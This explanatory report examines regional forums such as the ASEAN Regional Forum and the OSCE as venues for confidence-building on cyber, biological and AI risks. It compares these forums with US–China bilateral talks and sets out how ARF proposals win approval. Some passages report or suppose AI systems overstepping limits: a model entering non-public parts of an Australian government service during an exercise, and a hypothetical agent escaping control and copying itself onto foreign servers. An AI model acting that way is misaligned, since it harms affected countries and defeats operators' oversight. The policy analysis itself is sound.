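# Regional forums as venues for dialogue on AI safety, cyber threats and biological risks

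## What regional forums are and what they are asked to do about AI, cyber and biological risks

A regional forum is a standing body in which the states of one part of the world meet to talk about security. It is open to the region's states whether or not they are on good terms, it usually makes decisions only when no member objects, and it cannot compel a member to act. The best-known in Asia is the ASEAN Regional Forum (ARF), which the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) founded in 1994. Its participants include the United States, China, Russia, India, Pakistan and both Koreas, according to *ASEAN Regional Forum (ARF)* by Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade (DFAT). Europe's counterpart is the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 states include Russia, Ukraine and the United States.

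People also use "regional organisation" for alliances and for bodies that make law. NATO is an alliance whose 32 members promise to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all, and the states they worry about are not members. The European Union's 27 members adopt laws, including the AI Act, that bind both governments and companies. A forum offers neither a defence guarantee nor enforceable rules. Its advantage is that its members include adversaries, so a government that suspects its neighbour of an intrusion into its power grid can ask the neighbour about it directly. Memberships overlap heavily. Every NATO member also belongs to the OSCE, and the EU takes part in the ARF in its own right.

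### The main forums

| Forum | Members | Founded | How it decides | Secretariat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASEAN Regional Forum (ARF) | 28 participants | 1994 | Consensus, no voting | A small ARF Unit inside the ASEAN Secretariat, Jakarta |
| Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) | 57 states | 1975 as a conference; OSCE since 1995 | Consensus, with rare exceptions | Vienna |
| Organization of American States (OAS) | 34 states | 1948 | Majority or two-thirds vote | Washington |
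| African Union (AU) | 55 states | 2002, succeeding a body of 1963 | Consensus; failing that, two-thirds | Addis Ababa |
| Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) | 12 states | 1975 | Unanimity, consensus or two-thirds, by subject | Abuja |
| Conference on Interaction and Confidence Building Measures in Asia (CICA) | 28 states | Proposed 1992, first summit 2002 | Consensus | Astana |
| Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) | 10 states after Belarus joined in 2024 | 2001 | Consensus | Beijing |
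| Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) | 21 "economies" | 1989 | Consensus | Singapore |

The ARF reached 28 participants in July 2026, when its ministers admitted the United Kingdom as an exception to a moratorium on new participants, according to ASEAN's *Chair's Statement of the 33rd ASEAN Regional Forum* (2026). The forum began with no staff. Its founders wrote in its concept paper, ASEAN's *The ASEAN Regional Forum* (1995), that they expected no secretariat "in the near future", and ASEAN set up the present unit only in June 2004, according to the ASEAN Regional Forum's *ARF Directory*. The OAS figure includes Cuba, which has not taken part since 1962, and Venezuela, whose government maintains that it has left. The Congressional Research Service's *Organization of American States* (2026) adds that the United States, the largest contributor, is reviewing whether to stay. APEC counts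 economies rather than countries because Hong Kong and Taiwan are members, and its main business is trade.

Two of the eight, the OAS and ECOWAS, fit the definition of a forum only loosely. OAS members vote and can be outvoted. In August 2026 the organisation's Permanent Council voted 29 to 1 to call an urgent meeting of foreign ministers over Nicaragua, as ICTJ's *International Body Votes to Convene Emergency Meeting over Nicaragua* (2026) reported. ECOWAS fits even less well, because the decisions of its heads of state bind the members under Article 9 of its treaty, which the African Court reproduces.

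Organisations with that extra power seem to risk losing members. Nicaragua gave notice to quit the OAS in November 2021, after the General Assembly had declared its elections illegitimate, and left two years later. Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso, which ECOWAS had suspended over military coups, ceased to be members on 29 January 2025, according to Universiteit Leiden's *ECOWAS finally approves the withdrawal of Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso* (2025). Four departures are a small sample, and none concerned technology, but they suggest why the ARF and the OSCE, which have the sharpest internal rivalries, have kept to consensus.

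### Confidence-building measures

A forum's security work consists mostly of confidence-building measures (CBMs), which are agreed, usually voluntary steps that make states less likely to misread one another. The idea developed during the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union opened their "hot line" in 1963, and the 35 states of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), the OSCE's predecessor, included the first multilateral set of CBMs in the *Helsinki Final Act* (1975).

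The Helsinki measures began, by the OSCE's account, with the worry that a state could use military manoeuvres as cover for a surprise attack. Both blocs held huge exercises every year, and an exercise looks much like the opening of an invasion until fighting begins. The states therefore agreed to notify one another, 21 days ahead, of any manoeuvre in Europe involving more than 25,000 troops. The notice had to give the purpose, the states involved, the type and strength of the forces, the area and the dates. A state whose territory extended beyond Europe, which in practice meant the Soviet Union and Turkey, had to report only exercises within 250 kilometres of a European frontier. States could also announce smaller exercises and invite foreign observers on whatever conditions they chose. All these measures rested "upon a voluntary basis".

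A measure without legal force can still be useful because it sets a normal pattern, which makes departures from it informative. If states have agreed to give notice of large troop movements, a general who moves 30,000 soldiers without notice sends a signal, even though he has broken no law.

Pleil (2025), in *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures*, a study of how six multilateral bodies have carried out such measures, sorts CBMs by four functions, following the Norwegian defence scholar Johan Jørgen Holst:

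- *Information-sharing*: states exchange data on forces, budgets, doctrine or their reading of the law.
- *Notification*: they give warning of a large troop movement, or set up the lines over which a warning can travel.
- *Observation*: they let others watch exercises, inspect sites or fly over territory.
- *Stabilisation*: they limit military activity itself. Pleil calls this the hardest kind to negotiate.

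The order roughly follows how much a state gives up, which is little when it tells a neighbour its doctrine, more when it lets the neighbour's officers onto a base, and most when it accepts a cap on its own activity. Pleil also stresses that all CBMs have limits. They bind states politically, through reputation, and can slow an escalation that nobody wanted, but they cannot stop a government that has decided to attack.

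The OSCE began work on cyber CBMs in 2012. According to Pleil, the ARF followed in 2015, the OAS in 2017, CICA in 2021, the United Nations in 2023 and ECOWAS in 2024. The OSCE's list has 16 measures, 11 from 2013 and five from 2016, according to its *Our mandate on cyber/ICT security*. (Diplomats call cyber security between states "ICT security", for information and communications technologies.) Almost all the measures on these bodies' lists serve the first two functions, information-sharing and notification. The nature of the risks explains why, as discussed below.

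### Preventive diplomacy, consensus and the three tracks

Preventive diplomacy is more ambitious than confidence-building. According to *Diplomacy to Prevent What?* (2015), ASEAN took the term from *An Agenda for Peace*, a United Nations report of June 1992. Boutros Boutros-Ghali, then Secretary-General, used it to mean action to prevent disputes, keep existing ones from turning into conflicts, and limit the spread of conflicts that break out. In practice, this covers mediation, fact-finding missions and quiet visits by an acceptable third party.

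The founders of the ASEAN Regional Forum (ARF) planned three stages for it, starting with confidence-building, followed by preventive diplomacy and then "conflict-resolution mechanisms". By 2001 the third stage had become "elaboration of approaches to conflicts", a weaker commitment, and the ministers had also settled on a narrow definition of preventive diplomacy. The ARF's *Concept and Principles of Preventive Diplomacy* (2001) limits it to conflicts between states and to action by sovereign states "with the consent of all directly involved parties". The ministers conceded there that the definition had "proven to be controversial" and that it created no legal obligations.

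Because the definition of preventive diplomacy is restricted to conflicts between states, it does not cover a ransomware gang, a laboratory leak or a malfunctioning AI system until one government suspects another of being behind it. Confidence-building has no such restriction, which is one reason nearly all regional work on these risks takes that form. Another reason is the ARF's record on preventive diplomacy. Emmers and Tan's *The ASEAN Regional Forum and Preventive Diplomacy* starts from the premise that the forum has failed to move on to this second stage, and lists its large membership, weak institutions and strict regard for sovereignty among the usual explanations. *Preventing conflict in our region*, from the ANU National Security College, concludes that the region's mechanisms for preventing conflict lack the focus and urgency that the risk of war calls for.

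Both complaints stem from the consensus rule. The OSCE defines consensus in *Decision-making in the OSCE* as "the absence of any objection expressed by a participating State", which is weaker than unanimity because a government can let a text pass without supporting it. Under the organisation's "silence procedure", a decision passes if no state objects by a deadline, though all 57 must first agree to use the procedure. The participating states used an exception for gross violations, "consensus minus one", to suspend Yugoslavia in July 1992. A second exception, "consensus minus two", would let ministers send two states in a dispute to conciliation against their will, but they have never used it.

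*The Consensus Rule*, by the Helsinki Commission, the US government body that monitors the OSCE, argues that requiring consensus persuades difficult states to take part and prevents them from later claiming that others imposed their commitments. It also describes the drawback, which is that one state can block activities, new commitments, appointments and the budget. Any agreement that a consensus-based forum reaches on AI or biology must therefore be acceptable to its most reluctant member.

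Much of the thinking happens outside official talks, and diplomats use the word "tracks" to distinguish the settings. Track 1 is talks among governments. In Track 2, outside experts from institutes and universities meet without official standing and can propose ideas that no ministry would yet endorse. Track 1.5 mixes the two, with officials usually attending in a private capacity. The ARF's founders provided for Tracks 1 and 2 in 1995, and Track 1 has at times adopted language from Track 2. For example, the ministers' definition of preventive diplomacy began as a proposal from the Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific (CSCAP), a network of research institutes, according to CSCAP's *Promoting Prospects for Mediation* (2016).

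### Four risks

**Cyber operations** are easy to misread. A state that finds foreign code in its electricity network often cannot tell whether the code is there for spying or to prepare an attack, because the early steps of both look the same. It may not know whose code it is either. Pleil describes operators who plant foreign-language markers, reuse other groups' code or work through hijacked servers to shift the blame. Governments that can identify the culprit may say nothing for political reasons. Self-propagating malware aimed at one country has also damaged systems in many others. Pleil notes in a footnote, however, that none of these operations has so far led to an escalation of conflict. The danger is plausible and officials take it seriously, but the case for cyber confidence-building measures (CBMs) rests on what might happen in a worse crisis.

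**Biological release** can be an accident or an attack. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and the leak was not officially acknowledged until 1992. In 2001 someone posted anthrax to American politicians and newsrooms, and five people died. From across a border, either can look like an ordinary outbreak in the first days. Neighbouring governments have to decide whether to believe the explanation they are given, and a government that has hidden a leak once will find it hard to persuade them the next time. Biosafety measures are meant to prevent accidental releases, while biosecurity measures are meant to keep dangerous agents from thieves and attackers.

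**Military AI** covers weapons that select and strike targets without further human action, and less visible software that sorts sensor data, proposes targets or advises commanders. For a forum, the main concern is how another state responds to a malfunction, more than the malfunction itself. If an autonomous boat strays over a maritime boundary, the other side cannot tell whether an officer ordered it or the navigation failed, and it may have its own automated systems ready to respond. The closest historical warning, from 1983, did not involve AI. A Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Faster systems leave an officer in his position less time to question a warning.

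**Frontier AI** means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These models can fail, for instance by acting beyond what their operators authorised. People can also misuse them to break into networks or to get help with a biological weapon, so part of the risk from frontier AI is that it increases cyber and biological risks. A handful of companies build these models, most of them in the United States and China. Most members of most forums therefore get the technology from abroad, and they could suffer an incident caused by a system they had no say over and did not know about.

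### What the risks have in common, and where they part

AI, cyber and biological risks all involve dual use. Defenders test networks with the same tools that attackers use to break into them, a fermenter can grow a vaccine strain or a pathogen, and an AI model that finds software flaws can help either attackers or defenders. The effects cross borders easily. Private actors hold much of the relevant technology, including servers, laboratories and AI models, but they have no seat at meetings of foreign ministers.

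Verification is weak everywhere, and it is where current measures differ most from those in the Helsinki Final Act. The Final Act used a threshold of 25,000 troops, which an attaché or a satellite could roughly check. Pleil finds problems with each possible cyber equivalent. Cyberweapons are hard to count because there is no agreed definition of one, and malware is a file that anyone can copy in seconds. Inspectors would need access to national systems and might expose flaws that the host wants to hide. Budgets reveal little, since the same software and staff serve defence, offence and espionage, though she thinks spending and recruitment data could still show trends when combined with other evidence. Some intruders also leave no malware behind because they use administrative tools already on the machine. Most of these problems apply to AI models too, since they are also files. Biology offers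 somewhat more to inspect, such as buildings and equipment, but a visit to a laboratory shows what it could make more readily than what its staff intend to make. Observation and stabilisation measures need something to observe or limit, which is why the cyber lists mostly stop at exchanging information and giving notice.

The differences affect what a forum can usefully do. A cyber intrusion or a clash between autonomous systems may require a phone call within minutes or hours, while an outbreak takes days or weeks to become apparent and the argument about its origin can last for years. The army concerned was the first to know about a troop movement, whereas the first to know about an epidemic is probably a hospital, and the first to know about a problem with a frontier model is quite possibly an engineer at a company on another continent. States have banned biological weapons outright, but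 no comparable worldwide treaty covers cyber operations, military AI or frontier AI. A dialogue on biological risks can therefore rely on an existing prohibition, while dialogues on the other risks have to start from voluntary norms.

Regional forums have so far handled the new subjects within their existing areas of work. The ASEAN Regional Forum (ARF) works through five Inter-Sessional Meetings, held between the annual ministerial meetings. These cover disaster relief, counter-terrorism and transnational crime, maritime security, non-proliferation and disarmament, and ICT security. The chair's statement from the July 2026 ministerial meeting in Manila mentions AI once in 37 paragraphs, as one of the challenges of a changing ICT environment. It covers biological technology under non-proliferation and includes health security in a list of cross-border problems, alongside food and water. The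 forum has worked on some of these subjects for years. *ASEAN Regional Forum at Thirty* (ASEAN Regional Forum, 2024) lists best practices on disease surveillance from 2012 and a work plan on ICT security from 2015. AI has no Inter-Sessional Meeting of its own, and that list includes no text specifically on AI.

### The global processes that regional talks feed

Regional bodies can try out measures before global bodies adopt them. The OSCE, the OAS, the ARF and CICA all had cyber security measures before the UN adopted its first global list in 2023. In July 2025, UN members agreed to continue that work in a permanent body, the Global Mechanism on ICT security, which they planned to open by March 2026.

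The main treaty on biological risks is the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972. It has no verification system, and in 2022 its parties created a working group to discuss, among other things, whether it could have one. Autonomous weapons are discussed by a group of governmental experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose mandate runs to that treaty's review conference in November 2026. For AI more broadly, the UN General Assembly's resolution 79/325 of August 2025 created an Independent International Scientific Panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The Assembly restricted both to civilian uses. Governments that want to discuss military uses have to do so in the group of governmental experts, which deals only with weapons, or in a setting such as a regional forum.

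## Deciding whether a regional forum is the right place, and which one

Suppose a government wants other countries to adopt a modest measure in which each names an office that the others can contact when an AI system has caused serious harm abroad or escaped its operators' control. Before designing the measure, the government has to decide whether to propose it to a regional forum, the United Nations, a group of like-minded states or a single counterpart. That choice largely determines which governments will take part.

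### Arguments for the regional level, and the objections to them

Pleil argues for taking cyber measures through regional bodies because they are close to national authorities, their members share perceptions of threat, they include neighbours on bad terms, and they have established processes to build on. Each point applies partly to AI, and there is a serious objection to each.

A regional secretariat can help find the right official because it deals with the same few ministries every year. It may know, for example, that one country's cyber agency answers to the interior minister and another's to the army. Regional programmes can also allow for members' different levels of technical capacity. But most national authorities have little to report about frontier AI, because developers, often in other countries, hold the logs that would explain an incident. If the developer's country is outside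 the forum, the ministries inside it can describe little beyond the damage.

Shared threats make it easier to agree on an agenda. Countries on the same subsea cable or with linked electricity grids can all lose service from one intrusion, and an outbreak often reaches the neighbours first. But AI risks don't obviously follow regional lines. The same model runs in Lagos, Lima and Manila, so a flaw in it affects all three. Geography therefore gives a regional dialogue on biology a firmer basis than one on AI. Countries in a region can sensibly work together on the consequences of an AI failure, such as a shared grid going down, but they are poorly placed to deal with its cause.

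The strongest argument for using a regional forum is probably that rivals attend, since allies can already talk to each other directly. Pleil regards dialogue as an outcome in its own right, because officials who have exchanged information and experience have more reason to trust each other later. But governments choose where to raise a subject, and they tend to favour the venue where they expect the least resistance. In January 2015 the six states that then made up the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), including China and Russia, sent the UN a draft code of conduct for information security that stressed states' control over information on their own territory. The SCO had no Western members who could object while the text was being settled, and the UN never adopted the code.

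Using an existing forum saves a sponsor years of negotiation, but the forums' memberships overlap. The United States, Canada and Russia each belong to four of the six bodies in Pleil's study. A large foreign ministry can staff four sets of meetings, but a small one may send the same official to all of them. Pleil describes the landscape as fragmented and says states with few resources need help to navigate it. She hopes that exchanges between regions will lead them to converge on the same basic measures, such as contact directories and the sharing of national strategies. That would reduce the official's work, but it would also weaken the case for having several forums.

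Pleil judges that confidence-building measures (CBMs) within multilateral organisations have proved "especially effective and durable". Her evidence is a map of what states have done with their commitments, and it shows that they found it easier to agree on a text than to carry it out. It cannot establish that the measures improved the outcome of any crisis. The case for working at the regional level is therefore plausible, but there is little proof that it works.

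### Research on how states choose a venue

Political scientists have studied the choice of forum most closely in trade, where disputes leave a public record. Marc Busch, in *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade* (2007), asked why governments file some complaints under a regional trade agreement and others at the World Trade Organization. He argued that governments consider the precedent a ruling would set, as well as the ruling itself. A government that expects to bring similar cases against many trading partners prefers a precedent that applies across the WTO, while one that could face the same complaint itself prefers a precedent limited to the few members of the regional agreement. Busch illustrated this with two disputes, over Mexican brooms and Canadian magazines, which make the argument credible but are too few to show how often it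 holds.

Precedent could also matter for AI incidents. An American official might accept a duty to warn Beijing about a runaway model but not want the other 26 participants in the ASEAN Regional Forum (ARF) to expect the same warning. That concern would lead Washington to start with a bilateral channel, as it did in 2026, although it may have had simpler reasons.

Karen Alter and Sophie Meunier's *The Politics of International Regime Complexity* (2009) describes other things governments can do when institutions overlap. They can move a subject to another body in the hope of getting different rules, or deliberately create a rule in one body that contradicts a rule elsewhere. The SCO's draft code looks like an attempt of this sort.

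Amitav Acharya's *How Ideas Spread* (2004) gives more support to the regional level. It compares how two imported ideas fared in Southeast Asia in the 1990s. ASEAN adopted cooperative security, which had European roots, after local officials and scholars adapted it to the region's habit of informal consultation, and the result was the ARF. ASEAN rejected a proposal for members to comment on and help with one another's internal problems, because nobody could reconcile it with the rule against interference. Two ideas in one region are a small sample, but the comparison suggests that an AI contact list, which resembles things the ARF already does, would have better prospects there than a scheme for members to inspect one another's laboratories.

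In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp used the history of environmental, trade and security regimes to ask whether one global body would govern AI better than many overlapping ones. A central body carries more political weight and saves states from having to attend many separate forums. It is also slow to set up and change, and it may have to water down its rules to attract members. Cihon, Maas and Kemp expected fragmentation to persist and wanted somebody to monitor whether the separate bodies were organising themselves or falling short. Their evidence is historical analogy, and a sponsor still has to judge each proposal separately.

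### Five tests

A sponsor can put five questions to any forum.

1. Who holds the capability? News of a misbehaving model starts with its developer. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed an accord with the White House under which each is to have an internal team and an outside auditor watching over the safety of its models by 31 December 2026, as Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul* reported. Those people will presumably hear of an incident early. A forum without the United States has no member with authority over them.

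2. Who would be harmed? OpenAI has disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal exercise in June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The company reported no evidence of access to individual patients' records. The victim here was a country with no part in running the exercise, and an arrangement that leaves out such countries leaves out many of the people who need the warning.

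3. Are the rivals members? Australia and the United States are allies and need no forum in order to talk. Had the same model turned up in a Chinese ministry's network, officials there would have had to work out whether they were looking at an accident or an American operation.

4. Do a mandate and a secretariat exist? Officials need permission to spend time on the subject, and somebody has to keep the list of contacts current.

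5. Can the forum keep information confidential? A notice may reveal a flaw that nobody has yet repaired, and a government that expects a leak will send it late or leave out the useful part. Buildings matter here as well as habits. *Le Monde* reported in January 2018 that computers at the African Union's headquarters, which China had built, had for five years sent data to servers in Shanghai every night. China denied it.

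A sponsor can do little to change a forum's membership, which determines whether the forum includes the states with relevant capabilities, the potential victims and the rivals who need to talk. A forum that lacks a mandate, staff or secure ways to handle information may still be suitable, because its members can add these if they want to, although doing so takes time.

### The tests applied to an AI incident arrangement

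| Forum | United States and China | Who could be harmed | Rivals inside | Mandate and staff | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASEAN Regional Forum | Both | Most of Asia and the Pacific, and the EU | US–China, India–Pakistan, the two Koreas | Meeting on ICT security, none on AI; small unit in Jakarta | Doubtful if all 28 participants get every notice |
| APEC | Both | Pacific Rim economies, without India | US–China, China–Taiwan | Economic, with an AI initiative for 2026–2030; Singapore | Doubtful; no practice of security notices |
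| OSCE | United States only | Europe, North America, Central Asia | Russia–Ukraine, Russia–US | Cyber measures, none on AI incidents; Vienna | Best of the six; dedicated network for military notices |
| Shanghai Cooperation Organisation | China only | Much of Eurasia | India–Pakistan, China–India | Security, including information security; Beijing | Closed by habit; untested for this use |
| African Union | Neither | All of Africa | Ethiopia–Eritrea, among others | Continental AI strategy of 2024; Addis Ababa | In question since the 2018 report |
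| Organization of American States | United States only | The Americas | Few; Cuba takes no part | Cyber measures and a network of response teams; Washington | Workable among technical teams |

Only the ARF and APEC have both the United States and China as members. The ARF suits this proposal better because it deals with security, already brings together the officials responsible for ICT incidents, and includes India and North Korea, neither of which is in APEC. Its weaknesses are its tiny staff and large membership. A state with an embarrassing incident to report would want to tell only the one or two governments affected, so the forum would do better to keep a directory for direct calls than to circulate notices to every member.

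APEC has the advantage of close ties with business, and its leaders adopted an AI initiative in 2025. But Taiwan's membership makes it an awkward place for Beijing to discuss security. At the November 2026 summit in Shenzhen, Xi Jinping called for closer cooperation on AI and cross-border data flows. The documents the leaders adopted covered trade, connectivity and innovation, according to *APEC Summit* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

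The OSCE has the best mechanisms, but it does not include China. It would suit incidents in which Russia and a Western state might suspect each other, provided that no state vetoes the work. The SCO lacks the United States, but it includes China, as well as India and Pakistan, which might misread an AI incident between them regardless of who built the model.

Neither of the leading AI powers, the United States and China, belongs to the African Union. An arrangement there could still let members warn one another of attacks. If an AI agent broke into hospital networks in Kenya, for example, Ghana could hear about it the same day. But members would need help from the developer's government to find out what the agent was and how to stop it. The Organization of American States (OAS) is in a similar position, with the large difference that the United States is a member. Both powers keep diplomatic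 missions to the African Union, and China is a permanent observer at the OAS, so either body could invite a non-member power to name a contact without admitting it.

### The bilateral alternative: the US–China dialogue

A sponsor may wonder why anyone else should be involved if the two countries with most of the leading AI developers can reach each other directly. On 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a separate channel for incidents. Beijing published its own version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which differ slightly. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Donald Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the next exchange would come "by" November. Beijing called it the "AI Dialogue" and said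 it would meet "in" November. Asked about the name, the Chinese foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but it kept using its own.

Before the September announcement, Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a first session during trade talks in New York, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, which cited a Chinese commerce ministry briefing. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The Chinese public summary did not list those subjects.

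UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gives the 27th, evidently of November, as the confirmed date of the next session of the China–US AI dialogue. A caption in Gilad Abiri's Caixin column of 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still listed the session as due that month. There is no confirmed report that it took place.

The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. In an interview carried in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he also described the agreement more narrowly, as a bar on launching a "major military operation" without a human. The narrower version covers much less, since most military decisions are not major operations. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that the understanding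 appeared in no written statement after the talks, so there is no text to settle which version the leaders meant.

A bilateral channel can in principle be quick and discreet because only two governments have to agree on its rules, but the US-China channel for AI incidents largely lacks them. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out that the White House set no date for the channel to open, and that neither side has explained which incidents would justify using it or what information it would pass on. EconoTimes found no public information on who would staff it. According to the same report, Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria for giving notice and a common idea of how to respond, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution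 suggested starting with exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could hold up even that.

The dialogue also depends on the trade relationship. The Chinese commerce ministry places both the first session and the follow-up inside the trade consultation mechanism, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department again tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. Analysts who spoke to CNA for *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the chip curbs and an unfinished tariff deal could both test the détente. If the trade talks collapse, the people who run the AI dialogue may stop meeting for reasons unrelated to AI. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026)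 reports that the two militaries are to have their own crisis communications agreement. That agreement might survive a collapse of the trade talks.

### Coalitions and the United Nations

A coalition of willing states can start work without waiting for reluctant ones. One example is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, launched in November 2024. Members can share test methods that they would not show a rival. China was not among the founders, so the network could help its members understand an incident but would not help much to resolve suspicions between the United States and China.

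A UN process, by contrast, gives every state a seat, including the many that belong to no forum with either AI power in it. A single worldwide directory would also be less of a burden on small ministries than several regional ones. China and the Netherlands have jointly backed a UN role in governing military AI, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. The obstacle is the US government. VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. A careful sponsor could present the directory as a voluntary list of telephone numbers, which is far from regulation, but the government that matters most would be sceptical of a UN negotiation on AI from the start.

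### When a regional forum helps, and when it adds nothing

A regional forum is most useful to the countries that a bilateral channel leaves out. If an American developer lost control of an AI agent and it copied itself onto rented servers in Thailand, Malaysia and Vietnam, Washington might warn Beijing over the new channel so that China did not mistake the traffic for an attack. The September agreement does not oblige either government to call Bangkok, Kuala Lumpur or Hanoi, where officials could shut the servers down. An ARF directory would give Washington the numbers to call, and would give the three Southeast Asian governments someone to call if they noticed the problem first.

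Forums also give leaders a reason to be in the same city. The Shenzhen meeting took place on the margins of APEC, and NCUSCR's *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026) records that the first summit of the American, Chinese and Russian presidents did too. Sputnik reports that the three pledged in a joint declaration to discuss reducing nuclear risks. APEC negotiated none of this, and Trump and Xi had already met twice that year without its help, so the forum provided the occasion and little more. A smaller country may benefit more, because its minister cannot easily get a meeting with the Chinese or American side at other times.

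A regional forum is sometimes the wrong choice for a sponsor. Two allies that already have a working line of communication gain nothing from a second one. A forum that includes neither the developer's government nor the suspected rival can help victims share information, but calling it an early-warning system would mislead them. Rules on what a company must test before releasing a model, which Abiri wants on the US–China agenda next, belong with the governments that can enforce them. And if a proposed regional directory would list the same officials as one that already works, the sponsor would do better to ask those officials to accept calls about AI.

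## Winning a mandate and choosing who takes part

Suppose the government with the AI contact measure has chosen the ASEAN Regional Forum (ARF). As the sponsor, it needs to find partners before it starts. Its proposal must then go through officials in a fixed order before it reaches the foreign ministers, who meet in July.

The rules are in the ASEAN Regional Forum's 2020 *Guide to ARF Processes, Procedures, Practices and Protocol*, which is in a participants-only section of the forum's website. A research institute or company with a proposal therefore needs a supportive foreign ministry from the outset to check it against the rules and submit it.

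### From concept note to ministerial approval

The sponsor first writes a concept note, a short paper describing the planned activity. In July 2026 the ministers added a requirement that the note cite the line of the forum's plan of action that the activity supports, according to ASEAN's statement of the meeting. The sponsor also needs co-chairs. In its work plan on ICT security, the ASEAN Regional Forum (2015) required every activity to have one host from ASEAN and one from outside it, and left the hosts to find the money.

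The note then goes to the Inter-Sessional Meeting (ISM) on its subject, and after that to the Inter-Sessional Support Group on Confidence Building Measures and Preventive Diplomacy, which reviews proposals from all the workstreams. Senior officials endorse a list of activities, and the ministers approve it. The dates below come from the ASEAN Regional Forum's *Schedule of ARF Meetings and Activities*.

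| Step | What happens | Who can stop the proposal | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept note | Sponsor finds co-chairs and money, cites an action line | Any partner that declines or pulls out | Before April |
| Inter-Sessional Meeting | Officials who follow the subject question and amend the note | Any participant | 13–14 April (non-proliferation), 15–16 April (ICT security) |
| Support group | Officials check co-chairs and consensus, and review the draft list | Any participant | 12–13 May |
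| Senior officials | They endorse the list | Any participant | 9 June |
| Ministers | They approve the list | Any participant | 23 July |
| After approval | Co-chairs fix a date and hold the event | The co-chairs, by delay or withdrawal | The following twelve months |

It is unclear whether a proposal must be discussed at both an ISM and the support group before senior officials see it, or at only one of them. The ASEAN Regional Forum (2025) described the Guide as requiring discussion at an ISM "or" the support group, while the 2026 statement uses "and", so a sponsor should plan for both.

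The co-chair rule can hold up a proposal that nobody opposes. The ASEAN Regional Forum's *Co-Chairs' Summary Report of the 1st ARF ISM on ICTs Security* (2018) describes what happened to five proposals at the April 2018 meeting. Participants supported a revised plan for a directory of contacts and, after a small amendment, agreed to a Japanese–Philippine scheme for sharing national laws and strategies. They sent a proposal from the European Union and Singapore on critical infrastructure back for more consultation because it might overlap with the directory. China's proposal on emergency responses to ICT incidents had general support but no ASEAN co-chair. Singapore's proposed workshop had no co-chair from outside ASEAN.

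Both proposals that lacked partners eventually led to workshops. The ASEAN Regional Forum's *List of ARF Track I Activities* (2026) lists Singapore's in June 2019 and China's in January 2020, fourteen and twenty-one months after that meeting. The lack of partners probably explains much of the delay, so a sponsor should secure a co-chair before refining the text.

A proposal can also lose a co-chair later. The ASEAN Regional Forum's *Co-Chairs' Summary Report* (2025), on the support group's May 2025 meeting, states that a workshop on preventive diplomacy and climate change, due to be run by Cambodia, Timor-Leste and the United States, was dropped after American policy changed. It also states that the final list includes only activities with a full set of co-chairs and the consent of every participant. This is a reason for an AI proposal to have a third co-chair, so that an election in one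 country doesn't end the project.

Governments can still object later, but they probably do so less often. By July a proposal is one entry on a long list, and a government that dislikes it has already had several chances to say so in less conspicuous settings. A participant's absence doesn't seem to block proposals either. North Korea missed the support group in May 2025. It also stayed away from the ministerial meeting in 2026 for the second year running, according to Asia Business Daily's *ARF Chairman's Statement Adopting 'Complete Denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula'*, although the official statement records all participants as represented. The ministers approved the year's activities in both years.

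Getting from a first draft to a first meeting probably takes ten to sixteen months. Finding co-chairs and drafting the note might take two or three months before the ICT meeting. In 2026, just over fourteen weeks passed between the start of that meeting and the ministers' approval, and the interval was similar in 2018 and 2025. The event follows some months after approval. A workshop on outer space that the Philippines proposed in spring 2025 took place that November, and its workshop on identifying critical information infrastructure took place the following April. A sponsor that misses the spring meetings loses most of another year. A note intended for the 2027 ministerial meeting, which Singapore will chair, should be ready by about March.

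Many proposals lapse before or after approval. In May 2025, the support group heard of thirteen workshops and other events that participants wanted to hold in the coming year. The forum's list shows four of them as held by July 2026. Some of the rest may still take place, but the ministers complained in 2025 that the backlog was growing.

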